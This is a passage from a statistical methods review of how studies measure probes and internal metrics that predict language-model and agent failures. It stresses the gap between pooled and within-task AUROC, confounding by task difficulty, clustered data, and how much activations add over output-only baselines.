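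Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, describe a simulation in which 1.67% of randomly generated tables of this size showed a full reversal. This is only a rough guide to how common reversals are in real data, which are not random. An association changes size much more often than it changes sign. Kievit and colleagues warn that the risk of a reversal is greatest when researchers measure differences between people and draw conclusions about changes within a person. For example, people who respond faster on mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when hurrying.

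Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a similar result from Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs by coding agents. Failed runs were longer than successful ones within a single agent, but the relationship often reversed across different agents attempting the same task.

More often, the association disappears within groups. Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, gave four models the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages and had them reason in writing before answering. They then replaced one word of the reasoning with its antonym and measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell. A large fall meant the answer depended on the written reasoning. On knowledge questions, models depended more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident of their answers. The correlation between confidence and dependence on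 reasoning was −0.97 across the eight language averages, but it averaged −0.01 within languages.

Averaging removes random noise, so we should expect some difference between the two figures. But noise in the outcome would weaken the correlation within languages without flattening the slope, and the slope went from −10 between languages to about zero within them. Resck and colleagues found the same pattern in most of their other analyses. Over 216 combinations of measures and settings, the correlation averaged 0.47 in size between languages and 0.06 within them. Confidence could help someone choose which languages to study, but it would be almost useless for picking out individual answers that depend on their reasoning.

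Whether to use the within-group figure depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting failures on the mixture of prompts in the table above should use the bottom row if they know only the metric. If they also know the kind of prompt, they should use the row for that kind.

### How pairs of runs make up a pooled AUROC

Pooling affects the AUROC in a way that we can calculate exactly. The AUROC is an average over all pairs of one failure and one success, with ties counting as half. In data from a single model, each pair comes either from the same task or from two different tasks. If w is the share of pairs from the same task, the overall average is

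pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

The value of w is the number of failures times the number of successes within each task, summed over all tasks and divided by the total number of failures times the total number of successes. When the data include several models, the same identity holds with model-task pairs in place of tasks.

The two programming tasks from Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues come from Django, a web framework. The agent solved the easy one in nine of ten runs and the hard one in one of ten. Pairing each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes gives 100 pairs, of which 18 are within a task, nine from each. A score that depends only on the task ties on these 18, and each tie counts as half a point, for a total of 9. Of the other 82 pairs, 81 match a failure on the hard task with a success on the easy one, and the score ranks them correctly.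 The last pair matches the easy task's only failure with the hard task's only success, and the score ranks it incorrectly. The pooled AUROC is therefore (9 + 81) / 100 = 0.90. In the identity, with a within-task AUROC of 0.50, this is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.988.

The weight w shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and equals 1 divided by that number if every task has the same numbers of failures and successes. In one dataset that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used, with 500 tasks and ten attempts at each, only about 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task. Improving the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would directly add about 0.0003 to the pooled AUROC. A metric that detects failing runs would usually also rank pairs from different tasks better, but so would a metric that only tracks task difficulty. The pooled AUROC alone can't distinguish between them, and difficulty has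 accounted for much of the pooled AUROC in large collections of repeated runs.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same identity for mathematical reasoning and draws attention to studies with only one attempt per problem. In these studies w is exactly zero, so the pooled AUROC, however high, includes no comparisons between two attempts at the same problem.

Researchers also have to be careful when calculating how well task difficulty alone predicts failure. A common precaution is to score each run by the failure rate of the task's other runs, so that a run's own outcome does not help predict it. In the Django example, the agent failed the easy task once in ten attempts, so that failure scores 0 and each success scores 1/9. On the hard task, the failures score 8/9 and the one success scores 1. Every failure now scores below every success on the same task, which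 gives a within-task AUROC of 0 and a pooled AUROC of 0.81. The within-task result is an artefact of leaving out each run's own outcome. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid it by leaving runs out only for the pooled figure and using the task's ordinary average for the within-task one.

### Measuring within-task AUROC

Only tasks with at least one failure and one success contribute to the within-task AUROC. If a model solves a task with probability q, the chance that r attempts include both outcomes is 1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r. For a task that the model solves 90% of the time, this is 18% with two attempts and 65% with ten. Tasks with balanced outcomes also count for more. With ten attempts, an even split gives 25 success-failure pairs and a nine-to-one split gives nine.

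A within-task AUROC can therefore be very imprecise even when the dataset is large. If a score contains no information about the runs and has no ties, its within-task AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√(Σ F × S × (F + S + 1) / 12) / Σ F × S

where F and S are the numbers of failures and successes on each task and the sums run over tasks. For the two Django tasks this is 0.23, so a within-task AUROC of 0.7 would be unremarkable. For probes on the dataset of 500 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 usable tasks and a standard deviation of 0.019. They could expect to detect a true AUROC of 0.554 or more in at least 80% of repeated studies, but could easily miss anything smaller.

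Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 answers to each prompt and correlated the answers' probability with their correctness. Across prompts, these correlations were spread evenly around zero on five of the six benchmarks. Only the competition mathematics problems had a positive average. This affects majority voting, where a developer samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Giving more probable answers more votes often reduced accuracy, even though probability had distinguished correct from incorrect answers across most of the datasets.

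### Different failure rates in the Grounding Probes study

Pooling can raise an AUROC even without repeated runs, when the dataset mixes kinds of task with different failure rates. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built a detector for answers containing claims that the passages given to the model don't support. A second language model reads the passages, the question and the finished answer, and a probe on its activations estimates the probability of an unsupported claim. They tested the probe on 2,700 responses, split equally among question answering, summarising and turning structured data into text. The share of responses with unsupported claims ranged from 17.8% to 64.3% across the three kinds of task.

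Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.894, but its average over the three kinds of task was 0.859. When they combined the probe's score with that of a detector that marks unsupported passages, the pooled AUROC was 0.924 and the average was 0.901. They attribute the gap to differences in failure rate between the tasks and acknowledge that pooling makes their headline results look better. Failure rates also differed among the six models that wrote the responses, from 9.3% to 55.8%, and averaging over models instead of over tasks gave 0.896 for the combined detector.

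These gaps are small, and the probe remains useful within each kind of task. Pooling can matter much more for a weaker detector. MiniCheck, a model that judges whether a source supports a claim, had a pooled AUROC of 0.663 on the same responses, but only 0.490 to 0.605 within each of the three kinds of task. From the published failure rates, we calculate that a score based only on the kind of task would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.73, higher than MiniCheck's.

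Each comparison behind the 0.859 average stays within one kind of task, but it usually involves different passages and often different models. The average is therefore still not a within-task AUROC in the sense used for repeated runs. The dataset has only one response per model for each prompt, so it can't show whether the probe would distinguish a good attempt from a bad one by the same model on the same prompt.

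### Observations that are not independent

Grouping also affects how precise a correlation is. The study by Lu and colleagues has 2,750 opening turns, ten for each of 275 role prompts. A tenth turn from a pirate prompt adds less information than a first turn from a lawyer prompt, but the usual formula for a confidence interval treats both as equally informative.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an estimate:

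design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of observations per group and ICC is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between groups. The effective sample size is the number of observations divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. With ten turns per role and an assumed ICC of 0.8, the design effect is 8.2 and the effective sample size is 2,750 / 8.2, or about 335.

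The 95% interval for the lowest of Lu and colleagues' correlations, 0.39, then widens from roughly 0.36–0.42 to 0.30–0.48, which still excludes zero. Even if all ten turns of a role were identical, the 275 independent observations left would give an interval from about 0.28 to 0.49. These figures are approximate because the formula strictly applies to an average. For a correlation, the relevant ICC is roughly the product of the two variables' ICCs, so a value of 0.8 assumes that both the projection and the harmful-response rate depend heavily on the role.

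A cluster bootstrap doesn't require researchers to assume an ICC. They draw 275 roles at random with replacement, keep all ten turns of each role drawn, and recompute the correlation. They repeat this several thousand times and use the range of the middle 95% of results as the interval. The group to resample depends on the claim. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resampled model-task pairs for most of their intervals, but whole models when they tested whether a model's capability affected the results. Rathmayr and colleagues resampled responses to get an interval of 0.913 to 0.935 for their combined detector. Since the dataset pairs each set of passages with six models, resampling sets of passages would probably give a wider interval.

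Bootstrapping works poorly with only a few groups. Resck and colleagues had thousands of answers but only eight languages when they tested whether dependence on reasoning changes with the amount of text available in a language. They therefore used a randomisation test, reassigning the eight amounts of text to the languages in all 40,320 possible ways. The p-value is the proportion of these assignments that gave a slope at least as extreme as the real one. Adding more questions in the same languages would not increase the number of possible assignments.

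Mixed models offer another remedy. These are regressions that include a separate random effect for each group, and they can estimate the association between groups and within groups at the same time. For the Assistant Axis data, a suitable model would be

rate = a + b₁ × (role's average projection) + b₂ × (turn's projection − role's average) + role effect + question effect + error

The question effect is necessary because all 275 roles answered the same ten questions, so turns are also grouped by question. A single projection term, instead of two, would blend b₁ and b₂ and could hide a difference between them. The coefficient b₂ is particularly useful because it compares turns that share a role prompt. If, among these turns, those further from the Assistant were followed by more harm, the role prompt alone could not explain the association.

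## Task difficulty as the common cause of signal and failure

Hard tasks change what a model computes and make the model more likely to fail. A metric that responds to task difficulty will therefore correlate with failure, even if it contains no information about how a particular run will end. This is a common reason why an association is strong across a dataset but disappears among runs of the same task.

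### The causal structure

A metric and failure can be connected by two causal routes:

metric ← difficulty → failure

metric ← events in the run → failure

A task's difficulty for a given model is the same in every run, but what happens during each run varies. The model may misread a condition in one attempt and not in the next, which changes both its activations and its answer. A correlation pooled across tasks and runs combines the effects of difficulty and of these run-specific events.

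Suppose that the metric and failure are unrelated among runs at the same level of difficulty D. Their covariance over the whole dataset is then

Cov(metric, failure) = Cov(average metric at D, failure rate at D)

The metric and failure are positively correlated across tasks whenever the average of each rises with task difficulty. For example, suppose half the tasks are easy, with a failure rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 70%. Suppose also that the metric averages 0 on easy tasks and 2 on hard ones, and varies randomly around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Over all runs, the metric has a correlation of 0.43 with failure and an AUROC of 0.76. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.5.

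*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives a covariance of the same form for a related problem. Researchers who test whether a model follows changes to its written reasoning sometimes keep only the correct answers. This selects for easier tasks, on which the model may also follow the changes more often. Differences in the number of operations per task accounted for 21.9% to 42.8% of the resulting gap.

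Researchers can remove the influence of difficulty by comparing runs of the same task. With only one run per task, they can instead add an estimate of difficulty to the analysis. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), for instance, also scores its probes after adjusting for difficulty and the length of the reasoning. An inaccurate estimate removes only part of difficulty's influence. In the example above, if difficulty labels put one task in five in the wrong group, 64% of the covariance between the metric and failure remains within the labelled groups.

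### How researchers estimate difficulty

The simplest estimates of difficulty are human labels. LiveClawBench, a benchmark for AI agents, has three tiers of difficulty assigned by its developers, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found failure rates of 31%, 71% and 96% in them. Labels are available before a model starts work, but each task has the same label for every model, and a task that is hard for one model may be easy for another. Bulut sorted 89 mathematics problems by whether and how readily each of two small models solved them, and only 42 problems fell into the same category for both models.

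The pass rate of a model's other attempts at a task measures difficulty for that model. This measure requires repeated runs and is noisy when there are few. With only one other attempt, for example, the pass rate is either 0 or 1. Another model's pass rate can serve as a substitute. Across 500 programming tasks, the success rates of two models that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied had a correlation of 0.863.

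Researchers need a question-only baseline for a task that nobody has attempted, meaning a predictor that uses information about the task but none from the run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite work by Ge and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Ge and colleagues predicted an agent's success on new tasks with an AUROC of 0.786 from the problem statement alone, and 0.841 when they added other task features.

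A question-only baseline can also use activations. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) recorded activations at the last token of each question, before the model had written anything. The researchers subtracted the average for incorrectly answered trivia questions from the average for correctly answered ones, and used the difference as a direction to predict whether the model would answer correctly. On new trivia questions, its AUROC was between 0.734 and 0.826 in six models. A classifier that used only an embedding of the question's text (a list of numbers representing its meaning) did better in five of the six. But the direction did better when the researchers tested both, without retraining, on questions about which country a city is in. It scored between 0.732 and 0.880, and the text classifier scored between 0.663 and 0.710. Neither worked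 well on school mathematics problems, where the direction scored between 0.499 and 0.601.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that activations contain information about the model's own abilities that the text lacks, and the results on new subjects support this. But the direction, like the probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues, gives every attempt at a question the same score, so it can only measure how hard the question is for the model.

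Adding activations to a question-only baseline may also make little difference. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used question categories as difficulty labels, because accuracy ranged from 62.2% in the easiest category to 19.5% in the hardest. Probes predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best prompt-based baseline, a difference within the noise. They beat a word-count baseline by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse or invent an answer. The network's computation determines whether it refuses, while correctness also depends on facts outside the network.

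### Item response theory

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applies its simplest form, the Rasch model, with language models as the test-takers:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. A model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of solving a task with b = 0 and a 27% chance of solving one with b = 2. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) also fits two extensions. One multiplies θ − b by a task-specific number that sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The other adds a minimum chance of success, to allow for lucky guesses.

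*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimates task difficulty with item response theory, fitted to 12 models of varied ability, instead of using each task's average failure rate. An average depends on which models attempted the task, so a task that only strong models attempted will look easier than it is. If every model attempts every task, the Rasch model, a simple item response model, ranks the tasks in the same order as their failure rates. Item response theory is therefore mainly useful when some models haven't attempted every task, or when researchers want to put several benchmarks on one scale.

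The Rasch model assumes that a more capable model has a better chance of success on every task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each model and each task a position in a shared space and letting the distance between them affect the chance of success. If a task is unusually hard for one model, a difficulty estimate based on other models may not remove all the confounding from predictions of that model's failures. Repeated attempts help to show whether a model-specific correction is needed, because a single surprising failure could be chance or could mean that the task is unusually hard for that model (*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, 2026).

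### Bulut's tests on mathematical reasoning

Bulut first measured how well difficulty alone predicts success, using 192,315 public solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each solution by the pass rate of the model's other solutions to the same problem. This score ignores the reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its answer, and for 92% of the problems it depends on a single other attempt. Its AUROC was 0.873 (95% interval 0.870 to 0.876). Published probes that read activations during reasoning have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95, so their results could come largely from difficulty.

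To test this, Bulut reconstructed a published result from Joey David, who reported in 2025 that a probe on the first four tokens of a model's reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.84. Bulut used a public collection of a smaller reasoning model's attempts at 128 mathematics problems, with 256 attempts per problem, and ran the recorded text through the model again to recover the activations. With eight attempts per problem, the probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, using all the attempts, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.496 (interval 0.466 to 0.527), which is indistinguishable from chance. The same was true at nine later points, up to 512 tokens.

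The pooled AUROC dropped quickly, to 0.586 after 16 tokens of reasoning and about 0.55 after 32. Bulut attributes this to information about the prompt, which is still plentiful in the earliest activations but fades as the model writes. If the probe had been detecting mistakes in the reasoning, it should have become more accurate as the model wrote more.

Bulut trained this probe on pooled data, so it might have learned to recognise hard problems and missed subtler differences between runs. In a check planned after the main results, Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations before training. The new probe was at chance after four tokens, but after 32 its within-task AUROC was 0.556 (interval 0.522 to 0.588).

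Separate probes for each of the 22 problems found a stronger signal in three of them, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.92 after only four tokens. Some of 22 results will be high by chance, but when Bulut shuffled the outcomes within problems, the highest AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.76. In two of the three problems, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. In the third, the lengths were similar, and the content seems to have diverged early. These three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and the problems the model failed most often showed no such signal.

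Bulut also preregistered a test on other data, fixing the predictors, the outcome and the criterion for success before seeing the results. Two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, attempted 89 mathematics problems. The question-only baseline used the human difficulty level, the topic, five counts from the problem's text and the identity of the model. Bulut then added 15 summaries of the first 512 tokens of each run, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token and how much its activations changed from one token to the next. On held-out problems, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 with a 95% interval from −0.054 to +0.167.

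The test found no detectable gain, since detection required an interval that excluded zero. Bulut cautions that this does not demonstrate equivalence. For that, researchers must decide in advance how small a gain would be negligible, for example 0.02, and show that the whole interval lies below it. Bulut set no such limit, and a gain of 0.167 would be valuable. The test also had only 33 runs. For Gemma's 16 runs, the baseline's AUROC was already 1 and could not be improved. For Ministral's 17, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76. The reconstruction is stronger evidence, because its interval puts the average within-task AUROC after four tokens below 0.53, or below 0.57 if problems with more success-failure pairs count for more.

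### Repeated runs by AI agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked the same question about agents, which work on a task over many turns by running commands and reading the results. They used four public collections of repeated runs. The last column of the table shows how well early information from a run distinguished a model's failures from its successes on the same task.

| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Early within-task AUROC |
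|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.494 to 0.501 |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 0.498 to 0.542 |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10,000 | 500 | 0.513 and 0.509 (averages for probes) |

On the SWE-agent runs, a "difficulty oracle" that scored each run by its model's failure rate on that task had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. A predictor using the first five turns had a pooled AUROC of 0.686, so it ranks below the oracle on that measure. On LiveClawBench, predicting a run's outcome from the model's other attempts at the task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding the full record of the current run raised it to 0.923.

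The models in Latent Programming Horizons have public weights, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could replay the recorded tokens and train probes on the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. After correction for multiple tests, only one combination of layer and turn was significantly better than chance within tasks, with an AUROC of 0.551. The activations could still be used to identify the software repository, with an AUROC of up to 1.00, and they accounted for up to 98% of the variance in run length. For Laguna-XS.2, a baseline of three length measurements had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every turn tested, but the baseline's within-task AUROC was about 0.50.

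The signal grows as a run proceeds. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The same runs were used throughout, so the rise doesn't come from short runs dropping out. Measuring progress in turns also matters. One published predictor reads the first 25% of a run, which requires knowing when the run will end. Its AUROC was 0.630 with that cutoff, but 0.566 with a cutoff at a fixed turn that covered about as much of the run.

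Failures were easier to predict in weaker models. Across the 17 models in LiveClawBench, the correlation between capability and within-task AUROC was −0.662. AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, but the same trend appeared within model families. A monitor that works on a small research model may therefore fail on the stronger models that developers most want to monitor.

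Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget with simulated monitors of known quality. The replay already favoured tasks with a high chance of success relative to the tokens they needed. Stopping suspicious runs at the fifth turn increased the number of tasks solved only if the within-task AUROC was at least about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. The threshold is probably so high because a false alarm discards a run that would have solved its task, while a correct alarm saves only the tokens the run had left to use. The threshold also depends on the benchmark. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets between 2 and 10 million tokens.

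### Signals in complete answers

If information about correctness builds up during a run, correct and incorrect answers should be easier to tell apart once they are complete. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested this with certainty scores, which are computed from the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. One score is the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely and the twentieth most likely next token, averaged over the answer. Across five models and three sets of mathematics and science questions, its AUROC was 0.801 for pairs of answers to different questions and 0.583 for pairs of answers to the same question.

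Part of this difference comes from questions that a model always or never solves, since these can appear only in different-question pairs. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both correct and incorrect answers, their measure of how well average certainty ranked questions by the model's accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.666. However, the timing of the signals supports a real distinction between estimating a question's difficulty and comparing answers to the same question. Information about difficulty was available early and levelled off at around 1,000 tokens. Early certainty was nearly useless for comparing answers to the same question, and the most informative part was usually the final answer, with an average AUROC of 0.633.

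*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares activations from before and after a model writes a program. Two models wrote up to ten programs for each problem, and automated tests determined which were correct. The table gives the AUROC of the same kind of probe at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the code.

| Model | Position of the probe | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
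|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | End of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the prompt | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss-20b | End of the code | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, giving the probe access to the program hardly changed the pooled AUROC, although it raised the within-task AUROC from near chance to 0.620. For gpt-oss-20b, the program clearly mattered, and the within-task AUROC of 0.781 is one of the stronger results of its kind. But it fell to 0.623 when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on programs in one language and tested it on another. In this cross-language test, all their methods of predicting whether a program was correct had within-task AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.64.

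The highest within-task results come from diffusion language models, which start with masked text and fill it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that the same model wrote for the same problem. The best layer in each of six diffusion models had an AUROC between about 0.67 and 0.82, and a later experiment with one of them, DiffuCoder, reached 0.842. The DiffuCoder probe also distinguished correct programs from versions with one small error, such as "<=" in place of "<", with an AUROC of 0.670, so writing style is unlikely to explain the results.

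The figure of 0.842 comes from only 95 programs for 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, so the true value could be noticeably lower. We calculate that, with so few programs, an uninformative score would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.07 or 0.08. Choosing among a few dozen layers is therefore unlikely to account for the whole difference between 0.5 and 0.842. The probe also had no consistent advantage over the model's own confidence.

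Kirin's probe for logic questions is a rare example of a signal that, early in a run, distinguishes correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. Difficulty could still explain much of the result pooled across questions. On 1,164 further questions, simple features of the question combined with the model's confidence in its tokens predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. The signal within questions was strongest where the incorrect answer would state its conclusion first, so the probe may partly detect how soon a model will commit to an answer.

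### Using difficulty to route tasks and allocate computation

A reliable measure of difficulty would let developers send hard questions to a stronger model, make more attempts at them, or skip tasks that are likely to waste computation. In the replays by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, a policy that favoured tasks with a high estimated chance of success per token solved an average of 162 tasks with 2 million tokens. Taking the tasks in turn solved 53, and a policy that knew every success rate in advance solved 173. Adding an early monitor to such a policy brought no improvement.

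Zhou and colleagues combined the early and late signals in one system. It sampled answers to a question until 32 had high certainty over their first 1,000 tokens or it reached a limit of 256 answers, so hard questions tended to receive more attempts. It then weighted the vote toward answers with high certainty over their last 500 tokens. Compared with a simple majority vote over 256 answers, the system used 82.4% fewer tokens and raised accuracy from 78.71% to 79.54%. The early signal accounted for the entire reduction in tokens. Using it to decide how many answers to sample lowered accuracy slightly, to 78.44%, under a simple majority vote, but weighting the vote by the late signal more than made up the loss.

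Metrics with a high pooled AUROC and a within-task AUROC near 0.5 therefore have a practical use in routing. Campos and colleagues recommend their predictors for deciding which problems need checking, and Bulut considers routing by difficulty consistent with all of the results on mathematical reasoning. The argument supports the claim that a metric identifies tasks on which a model is likely to fail. Experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also support the more specific claim that activations can reveal which factual questions are hard for a particular model, even on subjects absent from the probe's training data.

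The argument does not support the claim that a metric detects a run going wrong, or that it can pick the best of ten answers to one question. Those claims need a within-task result, and the claim that early stopping saves computation needs a within-task result near the thresholds found in the replays. Routing does not always require access to a model's activations. The policy that solved 162 tasks relied on another model's record of successes and failures, so developers should compare an internal metric with such records, and with the text of the task, before using the metric to route tasks.

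## What internal access adds to information already available

An internal metric can predict failures accurately and still be useless to someone who could already predict them without seeing the model's activations. Its standalone accuracy is how well it predicts failures by itself. Its incremental value is how much it improves predictions made from information already available, such as the task text, the model's answer, or the probabilities the model assigned to the words it chose.

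*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 hallucination detection methods on six benchmarks, four of which put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, HaluEval, a score that only compares the wording of the false and reference answers had an AUROC of 0.98. This score can't be used as a detector because it requires the reference answer, but a probe with the same AUROC on HaluEval may have learned only wording. On the two benchmarks where models wrote their own answers, the wording score was at chance. Probes trained on labelled examples still reached about 0.91 on one of these two, but no method did significantly better than chance on the other.

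Hussain and Kantarcioglu discount any method whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the wording score. Such a small gap is a useful warning sign, but two scores with similar AUROCs can carry different information. Suppose a baseline has an AUROC of 0.85. A metric with the same AUROC adds nothing if it duplicates the baseline. But combining the baseline with a metric whose AUROC is only 0.65 would raise the AUROC to about 0.87 if the two were independent among both failures and successes, and all scores were normally distributed with equal variances.

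### Nested comparisons

To measure the incremental value of an internal metric, researchers compare two nested predictors. They train the baseline on the information a user would have when making the decision, and the second predictor on the same examples with the same information plus the metric. Both need the same split into training and test data, with all runs of a question on the same side, and researchers should choose every setting using only the training data. They then score the same test runs with both predictors and subtract the baseline's AUROC from the second predictor's. Bulut's preregistered test on mathematical reasoning was a comparison of this kind.

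The confidence interval should describe the difference between the two AUROCs, not each AUROC separately. Researchers can get it from a cluster bootstrap over questions, calculating both AUROCs on each draw because they tend to rise and fall together. If each has a standard error of 0.02 and their correlation across draws is 0.95, the standard error of the difference is about 0.006. Treating them as uncorrelated would give 0.028 and could hide a real gain.

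The second predictor must also retain the baseline's information. Kirin found that earlier versions of the logic-puzzle study did not ensure this. They compressed 24,576 activation features together with a handful of baseline features, which left the baseline with almost no weight, so the combined probe scored the same as one that used activations alone. With this method, the activations added 0.153 to the AUROC of token probabilities. After correcting the method and adding facts about the question to the baseline, Kirin found a gain of 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excluded zero depended on how the software broke ties when dividing up the questions, and it did so in 16 of 31 random orderings.

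### Activations compared with a strong output baseline

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) argue in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* that studies often compare hidden states (activations) with baselines that are too simple. Their baseline combines five kinds of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. They trained one predictor on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added the hidden states as a sixth score, so the thousands of activations could not outweigh the baseline by number alone.

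Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were tested on two cybersecurity tasks. The open-ended task required the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as an error if it contained a nonexistent identifier. The other task was multiple choice with four options.

| Task and model | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
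| Open-ended, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Open-ended, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.0387 (0.0264 to 0.0515) |

The hidden states alone predicted errors better in the open-ended task than in multiple choice, but for Llama, adding them to the baseline improved prediction only about a tenth as much in the open-ended task. The main reason seems to be that the open-ended baseline left little room for improvement. The gains were similar as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1, at about 14% for both models in the open-ended task and 16% and 17% in multiple choice.

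The open-ended baseline was so strong partly because the same invented identifiers recurred across prompts. For Qwen, a predictor that used only the identifier had an AUROC of 0.983, and it may have achieved much of this by memorising which identifiers were false. When Li and colleagues tested the predictors on one part of the identifier vocabulary after training them on the rest, Qwen's baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285. They had to redefine the errors and the activations for this analysis, so the two gains are not strictly comparable. Even so, the original gain of 0.004 or less may reflect this dataset more than open-ended questions in general.

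A weak baseline makes the gain from hidden states look larger. When Li and colleagues removed the token probabilities and the agreement among samples from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline, its AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined predictor's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. Papers should therefore report the AUROCs of the baseline and the combined predictor along with the gain, as well as the AUROC of the best single part of the baseline. Here, the generation signals alone had an AUROC of 0.826, slightly above the full baseline, so the improvement over the best output-side predictor was 0.023 instead of 0.029.

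The gain also depends on the probe. Replacing logistic regression with a small neural network reduced Qwen's multiple-choice gain to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero. A small gain may therefore mean only that the probe made poor use of the activations. Even the larger gains may come from a better estimate of question difficulty, since each multiple-choice question contributed only one response.

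### Probes on another model's activations

If a metric mainly measures difficulty, a second model that processes the same question should provide much of the same information. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the target's own activations and others used a peer model's, in both cases taken from the end of the question, before any answer.

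On the full sets of factual and mathematical questions, the best peer probe usually did about as well as the target model's own probe. Gemma's probes had a small advantage in predicting its own success on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best peer activations for predicting the other two models' success. This suggests that Gemma's activations represent questions better in general, not that they contain special information about Gemma.

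The target model and a peer model were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. Predicting whether the target was right solely from whether the peer was right would therefore be accurate at those same rates.

Ashuach and colleagues used those other questions to look for information specific to each model. They trained the probes on all questions but scored them only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. A probe trained only on this subset could learn to reverse the peer's outcome, which is always the opposite of the target's there. On all three factual datasets, the target's own probe now had a statistically significant advantage for all three models, but it had no such advantage in mathematics.

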